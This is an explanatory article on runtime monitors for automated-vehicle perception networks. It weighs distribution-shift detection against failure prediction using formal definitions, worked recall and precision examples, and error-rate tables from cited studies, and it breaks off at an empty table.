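# Should runtime perception monitors detect distribution shift or predict perception failures?

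## What does a runtime perception monitor do, and what could it be asked to detect?

An automated vehicle uses perception software, mostly deep neural networks, to work out from sensor data where the road runs and what objects are on it. Engineers train a network on labelled recordings and test it on others, but the vehicle will later meet scenes unlike any of them. The network also makes mistakes on ordinary scenes. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks the perception model during operation and raises an alarm when the model's output is unreliable.

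Researchers disagree about what such a monitor should detect. Some build monitors that flag inputs unlike the training data, reasoning that a network is least reliable on those inputs. Others build monitors that predict when the network is wrong, whether or not the input is unusual. Much of the disagreement is about how far these two aims overlap.

### From camera frame to alarm

A vehicle's camera might record ten frames a second on a city street. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a simplified pipeline for processing such a frame. The camera forms a digital image, and a pre-processing step may remove noise. A neural network called an object detector then proposes boxes around the things it finds, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Where several boxes overlap on one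 object, post-processing keeps only the one with the highest score. The remaining boxes go to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the detector outputs no box for them. The planner receives a list of objects that looks complete. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls this kind of failure silent, because nothing downstream indicates that an object is missing. Confidence scores may not help either, since an object without a box has no score.

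Production systems are more elaborate than this. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time into objects and learned numerical features. A further network uses these to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then verifies. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. It therefore monitors plans, whereas a perception monitor checks an earlier step, the description of the scene that the plan rests on. A trajectory that runs through an undetected pedestrian can pass any check that relies on the same faulty description. Neither post explains how much perception Waymo's layer shares with the system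 it checks.

A perception monitor can examine the input image, the detector's activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output), or the finished output, and some designs combine these. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts the literature by which of these a monitor examines. In most software, a checking routine can compare results with the true state of the system. On the road, no monitor has a list of the objects that are really there, so every perception monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs.

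The monitor also has to be fast. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, a car travels about 1.4 metres per frame, so if the monitor needs ten frames to detect a missed pedestrian, the car has 14 metres less in which to brake.

What the vehicle does after an alarm is a separate design decision, which most studies of monitors leave open. The mildest response is to slow down and examine the scene more closely, perhaps with a backup sensor. The vehicle could also switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect network, but Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that such controllers are hard to design when the vehicle needs a neural network to perceive anything useful. In practice, the vehicle often defaults to handing control to a human driver or making an emergency stop, but a handover is hazardous when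 the situation calls for a fast reaction, and hard braking can be unsafe on a motorway.

A *minimum-risk manoeuvre* is a more careful version of the stop, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safer state without human help. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, requires one when the person who is supposed to take over fails to do so. Its summary of guidance on the UN rules lists possible end states: stopped in lane, stopped on the shoulder, off the highway, or in the nearest parking spot. The UN rules also use the word "monitoring" for manufacturers' duty to track and report how their vehicles perform over time after deployment (UN News, 2026). A runtime monitor, by contrast, has to assess the current frame, or the last few seconds of driving, while there is still time to act.

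### Shift and failure

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model meets in operation and those its developers used to train and test it. A sensor frame is *in-distribution* if it resembles the training data and a *shifted frame* if it doesn't. Shift has two main forms. In a covariate shift, the classes of object stay the same but their appearance changes, for example because of fog, snow, darkness or a camera fault. The other form is novelty, where the model meets a class of object it has no category for. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose training labels include no dogs. Some cases don't fit clearly into either form, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when all the training images were taken in summer.

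A *perception failure* is an output that is wrong by a stated criterion. An object detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class, or get the size wrong. Researchers have to decide which of these errors count as failures and how large they must be.

What counts as a missed pedestrian depends on that choice. Yatbaz and colleagues, who work with lidar, label a frame as a failure if any road user in a corridor ahead of the car, 50 metres long and 11 metres wide, has no matching detection within 3 metres. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, work with camera images and count an object as missed if no predicted box of the right class overlaps the true box by at least 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Neither criterion counts ghost objects as failures. The lidar criterion accepts a detection two metres from a pedestrian's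 true position, while the camera criterion can reject a loose box around a pedestrian even though a planner might brake for it.

Not every failure is dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a missed pedestrian with a tree mistaken for a street lamp, an error that might not change how the car drives. Restricting the label to a corridor in front of the car, as the lidar study does, partly separates dangerous failures from harmless ones, but it doesn't account for the car's speed or what the planner was about to do.

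### Two ideal monitors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the disagreement into notation. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all possible inputs, $f$ the perception model, and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer for an input $x$. The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which the model is correct:

$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

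The ideal failure monitor outputs 1, an alarm, for everything outside that set:

$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Let $D_{ID}$ be the in-distribution domain, meaning all inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. The ideal novelty monitor raises an alarm for everything outside $D_{ID}$:

$$m^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_{ID} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

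The ideal failure monitor depends on the network $f$, but the ideal novelty monitor does not. Two object detectors of different design trained on the same images have the same $D_{ID}$, so one ideal novelty monitor would serve both. Their scopes will almost certainly differ, because one may miss small pedestrians and the other may miss cyclists seen from behind. Each therefore needs its own ideal failure monitor, which can become out of date when a software update changes the network's weights. Not having to change the monitor is a practical advantage of novelty as a target, but many working novelty detectors read the activations of the network they protect, so an update to the network disturbs them too.

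Guérin and colleagues wrote the definitions with image classification in mind, where an answer is either right or wrong. An object detector's boxes never match the true ones exactly, so for detection the condition $f(x) = \Omega(x)$ has to become "$f(x)$ meets the stated criterion". The truth $\Omega(x)$ can also be unreliable, because in driving datasets it is whatever the annotators drew. Keser and Knoll show images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, in which the annotators left out distant vehicles and a bicycle that the detector had found.

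Nobody can build $m_f^*$, because it would need access to $\Omega(x)$ during operation, and a vehicle with that access would not need $f$. The argument for novelty detection is that a monitor can at least estimate how closely an input resembles the training data, and this resemblance may be a good enough proxy for correctness.

Whether it is good enough depends on how frames fall into four cells.

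| | Perception is wrong | Perception is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Shifted frame** | Fog hides a pedestrian and the detector misses them. Both ideal monitors raise an alarm. | There is fog, and the detector still finds everyone. Only the novelty monitor raises an alarm. |
| **In-distribution frame** | On a clear day the detector misses a pedestrian beside a van. Only the failure monitor raises an alarm. | An ordinary scene, correctly perceived. Neither raises an alarm. |

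The two ideals differ on frames that are shifted but right and on frames that are in-distribution but wrong. Guérin and colleagues found plenty of both on image-classification datasets. A monitor that detects distribution shift raises alarms on frames that are shifted but right, which reduces availability, the share of time in which the system can deliver its service without interruption from alarms. It also misses frames that are in-distribution but wrong, which reduces safety because the faulty output reaches the planner without a warning.

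A classifier that knows only cats and dogs cannot be right about a frog, so for classification the table's shifted-and-right cell contains no novel classes. In object detection, whether the detector is right about a frame with a novel object depends on which errors the criterion counts. The lidar study counts eight categories of road user, none of them an animal, so a frame in which the detector ignores a dog on the road can count as a success. A monitor that reproduced those labels perfectly would raise no alarm for the dog. Even an ideal failure monitor is therefore limited by the list of errors used to define failure, while a novelty monitor does not need such a list.

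### The monitors that people actually build

Real monitors approximate these ideals in three ways.

A *novelty detector* scores how unlike the training data an input is. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) fit a statistical model to the network's activations on training frames. A new frame scores high if its activations are improbable under that model. They call the measure "failure-agnostic" because it doesn't use information about whether the network was right.

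A *failure predictor* learns from labelled examples of the perception model's successes and errors. Keser and Knoll run a trained detector on images it was not trained on, label each image "error" or "no error", and train a small second network to predict the label from the detector's activations.

An *introspective performance monitor* uses signals from the perception model itself to estimate a measure of perception quality. Rahman and colleagues describe one that predicts mean average precision, a standard summary of detection quality, over a sliding window of frames. Many papers also use "introspection" for failure predictors.

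### Scoring a monitor

All three kinds usually produce a number for each frame or window, and an engineer sets a threshold above which the number triggers an alarm. In the ten invented frames below, the detector fails on four and handles six correctly.

| Frame | Conditions | Detector | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear day | right | 0.05 |
| 2 | clear day | right | 0.10 |
| 3 | clear day | right | 0.20 |
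| 4 | clear day | right | 0.45 |
| 5 | clear day | misses a pedestrian | 0.35 |
| 6 | clear day | misses a cyclist | 0.70 |
| 7 | fog | right | 0.40 |
| 8 | fog | right | 0.65 |
| 9 | fog | misses a pedestrian | 0.80 |
| 10 | night | misses a pedestrian | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.5, frames 6, 8, 9 and 10 trigger alarms. *Recall* is the share of real failures that trigger an alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correctly handled frames that trigger an alarm, here one of six, or 17%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are justified, here three of four, or 75%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, the monitor also catches the pedestrian in frame 5, and recall rises to 100%. But frames 4 and 7 now trigger alarms too, so the false-alarm rate rises to 50% and precision falls to 57%.

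Any monitor can trade one measure against another in this way, so researchers also report a figure that does not depend on the threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. The failures in frames 6, 9 and 10 outscore all six successes, and the failure in frame 5 outscores three. The failure therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

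If the training data contain no fog or night scenes, the ideal novelty monitor raises alarms on frames 7 to 10 of the same set. It therefore catches two of the four failures and flags two of the six good frames. The ideal failure monitor, by definition, makes no mistakes on any set.

Results on real data are much worse. In the lidar study, 918 of the 6,019 test frames (about 15%) contain a failure, and the best monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 80% of the failures, it raises an alarm on 50% of the good frames; when set to catch 95%, it does so on 76%. The 80% setting produces roughly 730 correct alarms and 2,560 false ones, a precision of about 22%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose their monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

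Precision also falls as failures become rarer, even if the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. On a road where only one frame in a hundred contains a failure, about one alarm in sixty would be justified. Recall alone can mislead even more. One of the simple baselines in the lidar study, which uses only the detector's highest confidence score, reaches 98% recall by raising an alarm on nearly every frame, including 99% of those the detector handled correctly.

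## Why might an unusual input be a poor sign of failure?

Engineers could use novelty as a stand-in for failure with little loss if an ideal novelty monitor and an ideal failure monitor rarely disagreed. Guérin and colleagues attribute the use of novelty detection to a belief that a network is reliable on exactly the inputs its training data cover. They doubt this because the boundary of the training data is ill-defined, and because networks are often right outside it and sometimes wrong inside it.

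### Where the training data end

The ambiguity appears in an experiment by Guérin and colleagues on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. They brightened the test images in steps and recorded how often a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, still named the object correctly.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 0.937 |
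| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

At factor 2 the network has lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy, but it still gets four images in five right. Experimenters could reasonably label these images as either shifted or in-distribution. If they choose shifted, a perfect novelty detector will reject all of the images, including the four in five that the network gets right. If they choose in-distribution, it will accept them all, with an error rate three times the original. The same problem arises on the road at dusk, because the light fades continuously and the developer has to choose where day frames end and night frames begin.

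It can be unclear whether an image belongs to a new class. A picture of a dinosaur plainly doesn't belong in CIFAR10, but a picture of a dog can be so bleached that people would disagree about whether it still shows a dog. One group of researchers tried to settle such questions by having two people label each image independently and keeping only the images that both called out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues reply that the images people find difficult aren't necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. They also cite work on the geometry of image data, which found that test images almost never lie mathematically between the training images. In that strict sense, a network extrapolates on nearly every new image, and only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

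They do consider one definition unambiguous, under which a set of images is shifted if the network's accuracy on that set falls below a stated threshold. It depends on the network and applies to sets of images, so a vehicle can't use it to judge the current frame. It suits the slower task of detecting a decline over many frames.

### Right outside the boundary, wrong inside it

Even if the boundary between normal and unusual inputs were clear, a perfect novelty detector would misjudge some of the network's answers. In Guérin and colleagues' brightness series, the network recognises a cat at brightness factor 4, where most of its answers are wrong. The detector would reject that correct answer. It would also accept the wrong answer when the network labels an unaltered frog a ship.

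Some of these ordinary errors occur on training images. The ResNet-34 misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Those images are in-distribution by definition, so an ideal novelty monitor must raise no alarm on them, even though the developers already know the answers are wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, makes the same observation and defines the monitor's task as detecting failure rather than novelty.

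### Testing a perfect novelty detector

Researchers can simulate a perfect novelty detector in an experiment because they know which images they altered or brought in from elsewhere, although nobody can build one for the open road. Guérin and colleagues simulated one to find out how many of a network's errors it would catch.

They started from three collections of ordinary images: CIFAR10, the similar CIFAR100 with a hundred classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine shifted sets. Three came from other datasets with different classes, three contained images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images, which carry small alterations computed to make a network fail. Testing these 27 pairings with two network architectures, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 scenarios. In each one, the researchers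 counted every shifted image as an alarm and every ordinary image as accepted, then compared the alarms with the network's actual errors.

Novelty detection should work best on new classes, because the network misclassifies every image from them and so precision is always 1. Even so, the median recall over the 18 new-class scenarios was below 0.93. In most of them, more than 7% of the network's errors were on ordinary images and triggered no alarm. Recall was lower for images with changed appearance and for adversarial images. Precision was lower for these images too, because the networks classified many of them correctly.

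A second experiment compared six real monitors. Two examine the network's activations: one measures their statistical distance from the training activations, and the other, called Outside-the-Box, raises an alarm when they leave the range that the training images produced. The remaining four use the network's output scores, two of them after clipping unusually large activations. The researchers compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, first on finding shifted images and then on finding errors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on errors, but not on shifted images. Clipping also helped most visibly on errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its results on shifted images could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

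That comparison somewhat overstated how well most of the monitors perform. Outside-the-Box needs no threshold, but each of the other five used the threshold that gave it the best balance of precision and recall, which requires labelled test data to find. The result therefore shows how well the monitors could do with good tuning.

The 127 misclassified training images prompted a third experiment. Outside-the-Box's range is set from the training images, and a few extreme activations can widen that range considerably. The researchers fitted a simple version of the monitor twice, once on all the training data and once on only the images the network classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images raised mean recall from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision was 0.68 both times, although a statistical test detected a slight loss. The gain in recall is small but consistent across scenarios, and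 it requires only labels that developers already have.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues reject using good results on novelty detection as evidence that a system is safe, a narrower conclusion than the title might suggest. They treat novelty and failure as two ways of evaluating a monitor, and they expect that most methods designed for novelty detection can also detect errors without modification. They also recommend including shifted images in tests of error detection.

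### How far these experiments carry over to driving

The networks in these experiments classify small pictures, each with one correct label. A driving detector has to locate many objects in a large scene, and it can be right about most of them and wrong about one. The changes in appearance are also artificial. A brightness filter treats every pixel alike, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and darkness comes with headlights and reflections.

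The share of shifted images matters more than either of these, because the experimenters chose it. For example, the ResNet-34 is wrong on 6.3% of the original images and 44.8% of those brightened by a factor of 3. If a test contains equal numbers of both, a perfect novelty detector catches 88% of the errors. If only one image in ten is brightened, the same detector catches 44%, even though the network and the shift have not changed.

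The same arithmetic explains much of the result for new classes. If a test set has equal numbers of ordinary and novel images, and the network errs on every novel image and 7.5% of ordinary ones, a perfect novelty detector catches errors with a recall of 0.93. The experiments therefore show that such a detector misses errors, but their recall figures don't predict how many it would miss on a road.

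### Ten thousand frames

In an invented example, a car records 10,000 frames, of which 1,000 are shifted. Its perception fails on 10% of the shifted frames and 2% of the in-distribution frames.

| | Failures | Correctly handled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shifted frames** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| **In-distribution frames** | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| **All frames** | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

The failure rate is five times as high in shifted frames as in ordinary ones, but most failures occur in ordinary frames because there are nine times as many of them. A perfect novelty detector raises an alarm on each of the 1,000 shifted frames. It catches 100 of the 280 failures, a recall of 36%, and its other 900 alarms are false.

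To generalise, let $s$ be the share of frames that are shifted, $e_{\text{out}}$ the failure rate in shifted frames and $e_{\text{in}}$ the failure rate in in-distribution frames. Failures in shifted frames make up a fraction $s\,e_{\text{out}}$ of all frames, and failures in ordinary frames make up $(1-s)\,e_{\text{in}}$. A perfect novelty detector catches every failure in a shifted frame and no others, so its recall is

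$$R = \frac{s\,e_{\text{out}}}{s\,e_{\text{out}} + (1-s)\,e_{\text{in}}}$$

Its precision is simply $e_{\text{out}}$, because all of its alarms fall on shifted frames.

Now suppose perception fails on every shifted frame, so $e_{\text{out}} = 1$. With the other numbers unchanged, recall is $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.018)$, or about 85%. Even a perfect novelty detector would still miss the 180 failures in ordinary frames.

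Writing $k$ for the ratio $e_{\text{out}}/e_{\text{in}}$ puts the formula in a handier form:

$$R = \frac{k}{k + (1-s)/s}$$

When a tenth of the frames are shifted, $(1-s)/s$ is 9, so perception has to fail nine times as often in shifted frames as in ordinary ones before a perfect novelty detector catches half of the failures. The detector's recall also rises when perception improves on ordinary frames. If the ordinary failure rate in the example falls from 2% to 1%, recall rises from 36% to 53% with no change to the detector.

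### Measured error rates

The failure rates in that example and their ratio of five are invented. Several studies have measured how driving perception performs in different conditions, and most of the ratios they found are smaller.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, then tested the detectors on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them.

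| Condition | Cars missed | Pedestrians missed | Car detections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 19.4% | 40.8% | 51.7% |
| Fog | 17.2% | 47.1% | 64.8% |
| Snow | 16.0% | 44.3% | 71.6% |
| Rain | 20.7% | 51.8% | 73.8% |
| Night | 31.5% | 61.0% | 82.0% |

These rates are per object in single images, so they are a poor guide to how often a complete vehicle would overlook someone in its path. The comparison between conditions matters more here. Night raises the miss rate for both cars and pedestrians by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6. In fog and snow, the detector misses slightly fewer cars than on clear days, so an alarm for fog would predict missed cars worse than chance. However, false detections of cars (last column) become more common in every unfamiliar condition, so whether fog counts as harmful depends partly on whether the failure criterion includes them.

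The datasets in this comparison also differ in more than weather. The clear test images contain about eleven labelled cars each, while the fog and night images contain about four. Sparser traffic may make the cars easier to find, which would hide some of the effect of the fog.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) avoided that problem by comparing day and night within BDD100K. Their detector, YOLOv8x, was trained on general photographs. At a confidence threshold chosen so that it missed 20% of objects on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold brought night-time misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. Even at the lowest confidence score the researchers allowed, the detector missed 11% to 18% of objects.

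In classification, error rates vary more from one kind of unusual input to another. For *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) cropped single objects from BDD100K images and trained networks to classify them. Their most robust network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, was wrong on 5.2% of ordinary test crops and on 27.1% of the same crops under simulated heavy rain. But on cars and pedestrians from KITTI, recorded in Germany with a different camera, its error rate was only 3.5%, compared with 4.9% for the same two classes in BDD100K. Canadian winter scenes raised the error rate mildly, to 7.2%, though the training crops already included some snow. On corner cases, meaning familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar forms, such as concrete mixers or seated people, the network was wrong 10.5% of the time.

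The next table uses the formula to calculate recall from these rates, assuming that a tenth of the objects appear in the unusual condition and that a monitor detects that condition perfectly. For comparison, an alarm on a random tenth of the objects would catch 10% of the errors.

| Errors counted | Usual error rate | Error rate in the unusual condition | Ratio | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
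| Invented example | 2% | 10% | 5.0 | 36% |
| Missed cars, fog (Mahin and colleagues) | 19.4% | 17.2% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Missed pedestrians, night (Mahin and colleagues) | 40.8% | 61.0% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Missed objects, night (Taylor and colleagues) | 20% | 28–36% | 1.4–1.8 | 13–17% |
| Misclassified crops, new city and camera (Diet and colleagues) | 4.9% | 3.5% | 0.7 | 7% |
| Misclassified crops, real winter weather (Diet and colleagues) | 4.9% | 7.2% | 1.5 | 14% |
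| Misclassified crops, corner cases (Diet and colleagues) | 4.9% | 10.5% | 2.1 | 19% |
| Misclassified crops, simulated heavy rain (Diet and colleagues) | 5.2% | 27.1% | 5.2 | 37% |

Only the simulated heavy rain matches the ratio in the invented example. The table's ratios for real weather and real darkness run from 0.9 to 1.8, so the example makes novelty detection look better than these results do. The table counts objects, and a monitor that judges whole frames could do even worse. If one miss makes a frame a failure, a crowded frame can easily fail even in good conditions, which brings the failure rates of ordinary and shifted frames closer together.

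A system with broad training data can even do better in conditions that people consider difficult. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Qualcomm camera-and-lidar system on 221,068 driving sequences. It missed 0.67% of traffic signs by day and 0.17% at night, and 0.52% in clear weather, 0.27% in heavy snow and 0.72% in fog. Signs are an unusually favourable case, because their reflective coating returns a strong lidar signal whatever the light. Night is also not a shift for this system, since its data come from more than 60 countries and include plenty of night driving. The largest gap was between road types, with the system missing 0.32% of signs in towns and 1.16% on highways. Highways account for a quarter of the sequences, so a novelty detector fitted to similar data would be unlikely to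 flag highway driving as unusual.

### When shift is a useful proxy

However, a proxy can be useful without being perfect. In the invented example, the novelty detector catches 100 failures, while an alarm on 1,000 random frames would catch 28. Shift is a better guide than chance whenever perception fails more often in shifted frames ($k > 1$), as it does in most of the conditions in the table.

A monitor that people rely on must meet stricter conditions. Shifted frames contain most of the failures only if $k$ exceeds $(1-s)/s$, which is 9 when 10% of frames are shifted, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. If 1% of frames are shifted and perception fails on 2% of ordinary frames, a perfect novelty detector catches only about a third of the failures, even when perception fails on every shifted frame. The detector's precision equals $e_{\text{out}}$, so most of its alarms are justified only if perception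 fails on most shifted frames.

Recall also rises when shifted frames become common, as they would if a company moved its cars to an unfamiliar country. With 90% of frames shifted and the example's failure rates, a perfect novelty detector catches 98% of the failures. But it raises an alarm on nine frames in ten, so the car is almost never available. Shift is a good proxy for failure when failures on ordinary frames are very rare and the shift is severe enough to usually cause failure.

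Some shifts do cause severe failures. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset with graded levels of fog, a detector trained on clear scenes missed 44% of objects in light fog, 56% in moderate fog and 75% in dense fog. A detector trained on fog missed 41% in dense fog, so much of the first detector's higher miss rate there came from unfamiliarity with fog. For the first detector, an alarm in dense fog would usually have been a correct warning of failure, but an alarm in light fog would have been less useful.

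Real night images can also remain difficult for an object detector after they become familiar. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained the same detector on sets of 40,000 images with different proportions of day and night, then tested it at night. Training on day images alone gave a mean average precision of 31.8%. Replacing 5,000 of them with night images raised the score to 41.9%, but an even split raised it only to 45.5%. Many errors remained even though night images were now in-distribution. A novelty detector fitted to the evenly split training set should accept night images, including the ones on which the object detector fails.

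Developers often can't tell in advance how harmful a shift will be. In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on BDD100K and tested it on cars and people in two other driving datasets, KITTI and one from the company Lyft. Its mean average precision was 40.6% on BDD100K, 37.1% on KITTI and 5.3% on the Lyft data. An ideal novelty monitor would have treated both new datasets alike, even though an alarm would have been largely unnecessary on KITTI and fully justified on the Lyft data.

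This uncertainty is a reason to keep a novelty detector. Developers can measure the ordinary failure rate before release and decide whether to accept it, but they can't do this for conditions they never tested. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position. The paper, which Guérin co-wrote, repeats that novelty is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors, but it still includes novelty detectors alongside two other kinds of monitor. One checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, and the other looks for the model's own errors. The three are complementary because an input can be a threat without causing a failure, and a failure can occur without any visible threat in the input.

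A real novelty detector could be more useful than the ideal one, which treats light fog and dense fog alike. If the real detector's score rises with the severity of the shift, a well-chosen threshold can flag the harmful cases without flagging the mild ones. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides some evidence for this in driving. Novelty scores from large general-purpose image networks identified images on which a separate perception model had a higher risk of error, even though the scores used no information from that model.

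## What does a novelty detector measure, and when does that pick out errors?

A novelty detector can compute its score from the network's activations or from the network's output, and this choice largely determines whether the score rises with the risk of error.

### Distance and probability

An image classifier first turns an image $x$ into a long list of numbers $e(x)$, called the image's *features*, and then turns the features into a probability for each class it was trained to recognize.

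A feature-based detector compares the features of a new image with those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, written here in its squared form:

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how widely features scatter around those averages. The detector computes the distance to every class and keeps the smallest. The term $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little among the training images. If a feature varies independently of the others, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance when its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10. If even the smallest distance is large, the image resembles none of the training classes. Other detectors, such as the one Advani and colleagues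 built, replace the distance with a probability density fitted to the training features.

An output-based detector needs only the highest class probability:

$$p_{\max}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The detector uses the network's highest class probability as its score and raises an alarm when that score is low. It would raise an alarm if the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.48 and "dog" 0.45, but not if it gave "cat" 0.97. The network already computes these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

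*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses this number both to find a classifier's errors and to find images from another distribution, which it defines as separate tasks. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the number separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, and photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.95. For CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.91.

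The probability itself is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. The CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave 91% to random noise. But misclassified and unfamiliar images tend to get lower probabilities than correctly classified ones, and a monitor with a well-chosen threshold needs only that difference.

### What the two scores leave out

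The two tasks are different, even though one score did well on both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither feature scores nor output scores measure novelty. A feature score measures whether an image's features lie far from those of the training images, and an output score measures whether the network is undecided between the labels it knows. An image from a different distribution can have ordinary features and get a confident label, so both scores can miss it.

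In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. A network can separate cats from trucks and aeroplanes without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

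Networks trained on many more classes have richer features, but some of the overlap remains. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each set of unfamiliar images, they trained a linear classifier, the *oracle*, to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images in advance, so the oracle should be hard to beat, but it still misclassified some images on the more difficult sets. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based detector. This is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible one might separate more images. Scale reduced the overlap slowly. Even for a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest set was more than 5 percentage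 points below perfect.

Detectors also lose accuracy when the features do contain the relevant difference. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, and most directions are irrelevant to a particular kind of novelty. The researchers used the unfamiliar images to find the 32 to 256 most useful directions and computed the distance using only those. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on other sets, so a developer can't know which directions to keep without knowing what the vehicle will encounter.

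A more accurate model of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Ordinary inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and shifted inputs from one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The inputs 2 and −2 have equal density under the ordinary distribution, so a density-based detector gives them the same score. However, the shifted distribution is about seven times as likely as the ordinary one to produce a 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce a −2. The quantity that separates them is a ratio:

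$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{shifted})}{p(x \mid \text{ordinary})}$$

The training data determine only the denominator. In one test on ImageNet features, making the density model fit the training data less well steadily improved its detection of new classes.

### Why a poor novelty score can still find errors

Much of this criticism matters less for a failure monitor. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Li and colleagues found that networks are unusually uncertain about these photographs, even though the photographs come from the training distribution. Output scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A novelty detector is wrong to flag such a photograph, but a failure monitor may well be right to, since a network that is uncertain between labels is more likely to choose the wrong one.

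The highest class probability doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong. The same researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Label uncertainty should therefore be most useful for familiar classes, while feature distance is most likely to help with new ones.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found roughly that pattern. They ranked a classifier's answers by each score and averaged the error rate among accepted answers over all possible thresholds. The table shows their results for a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-100. Lower values are better.

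| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
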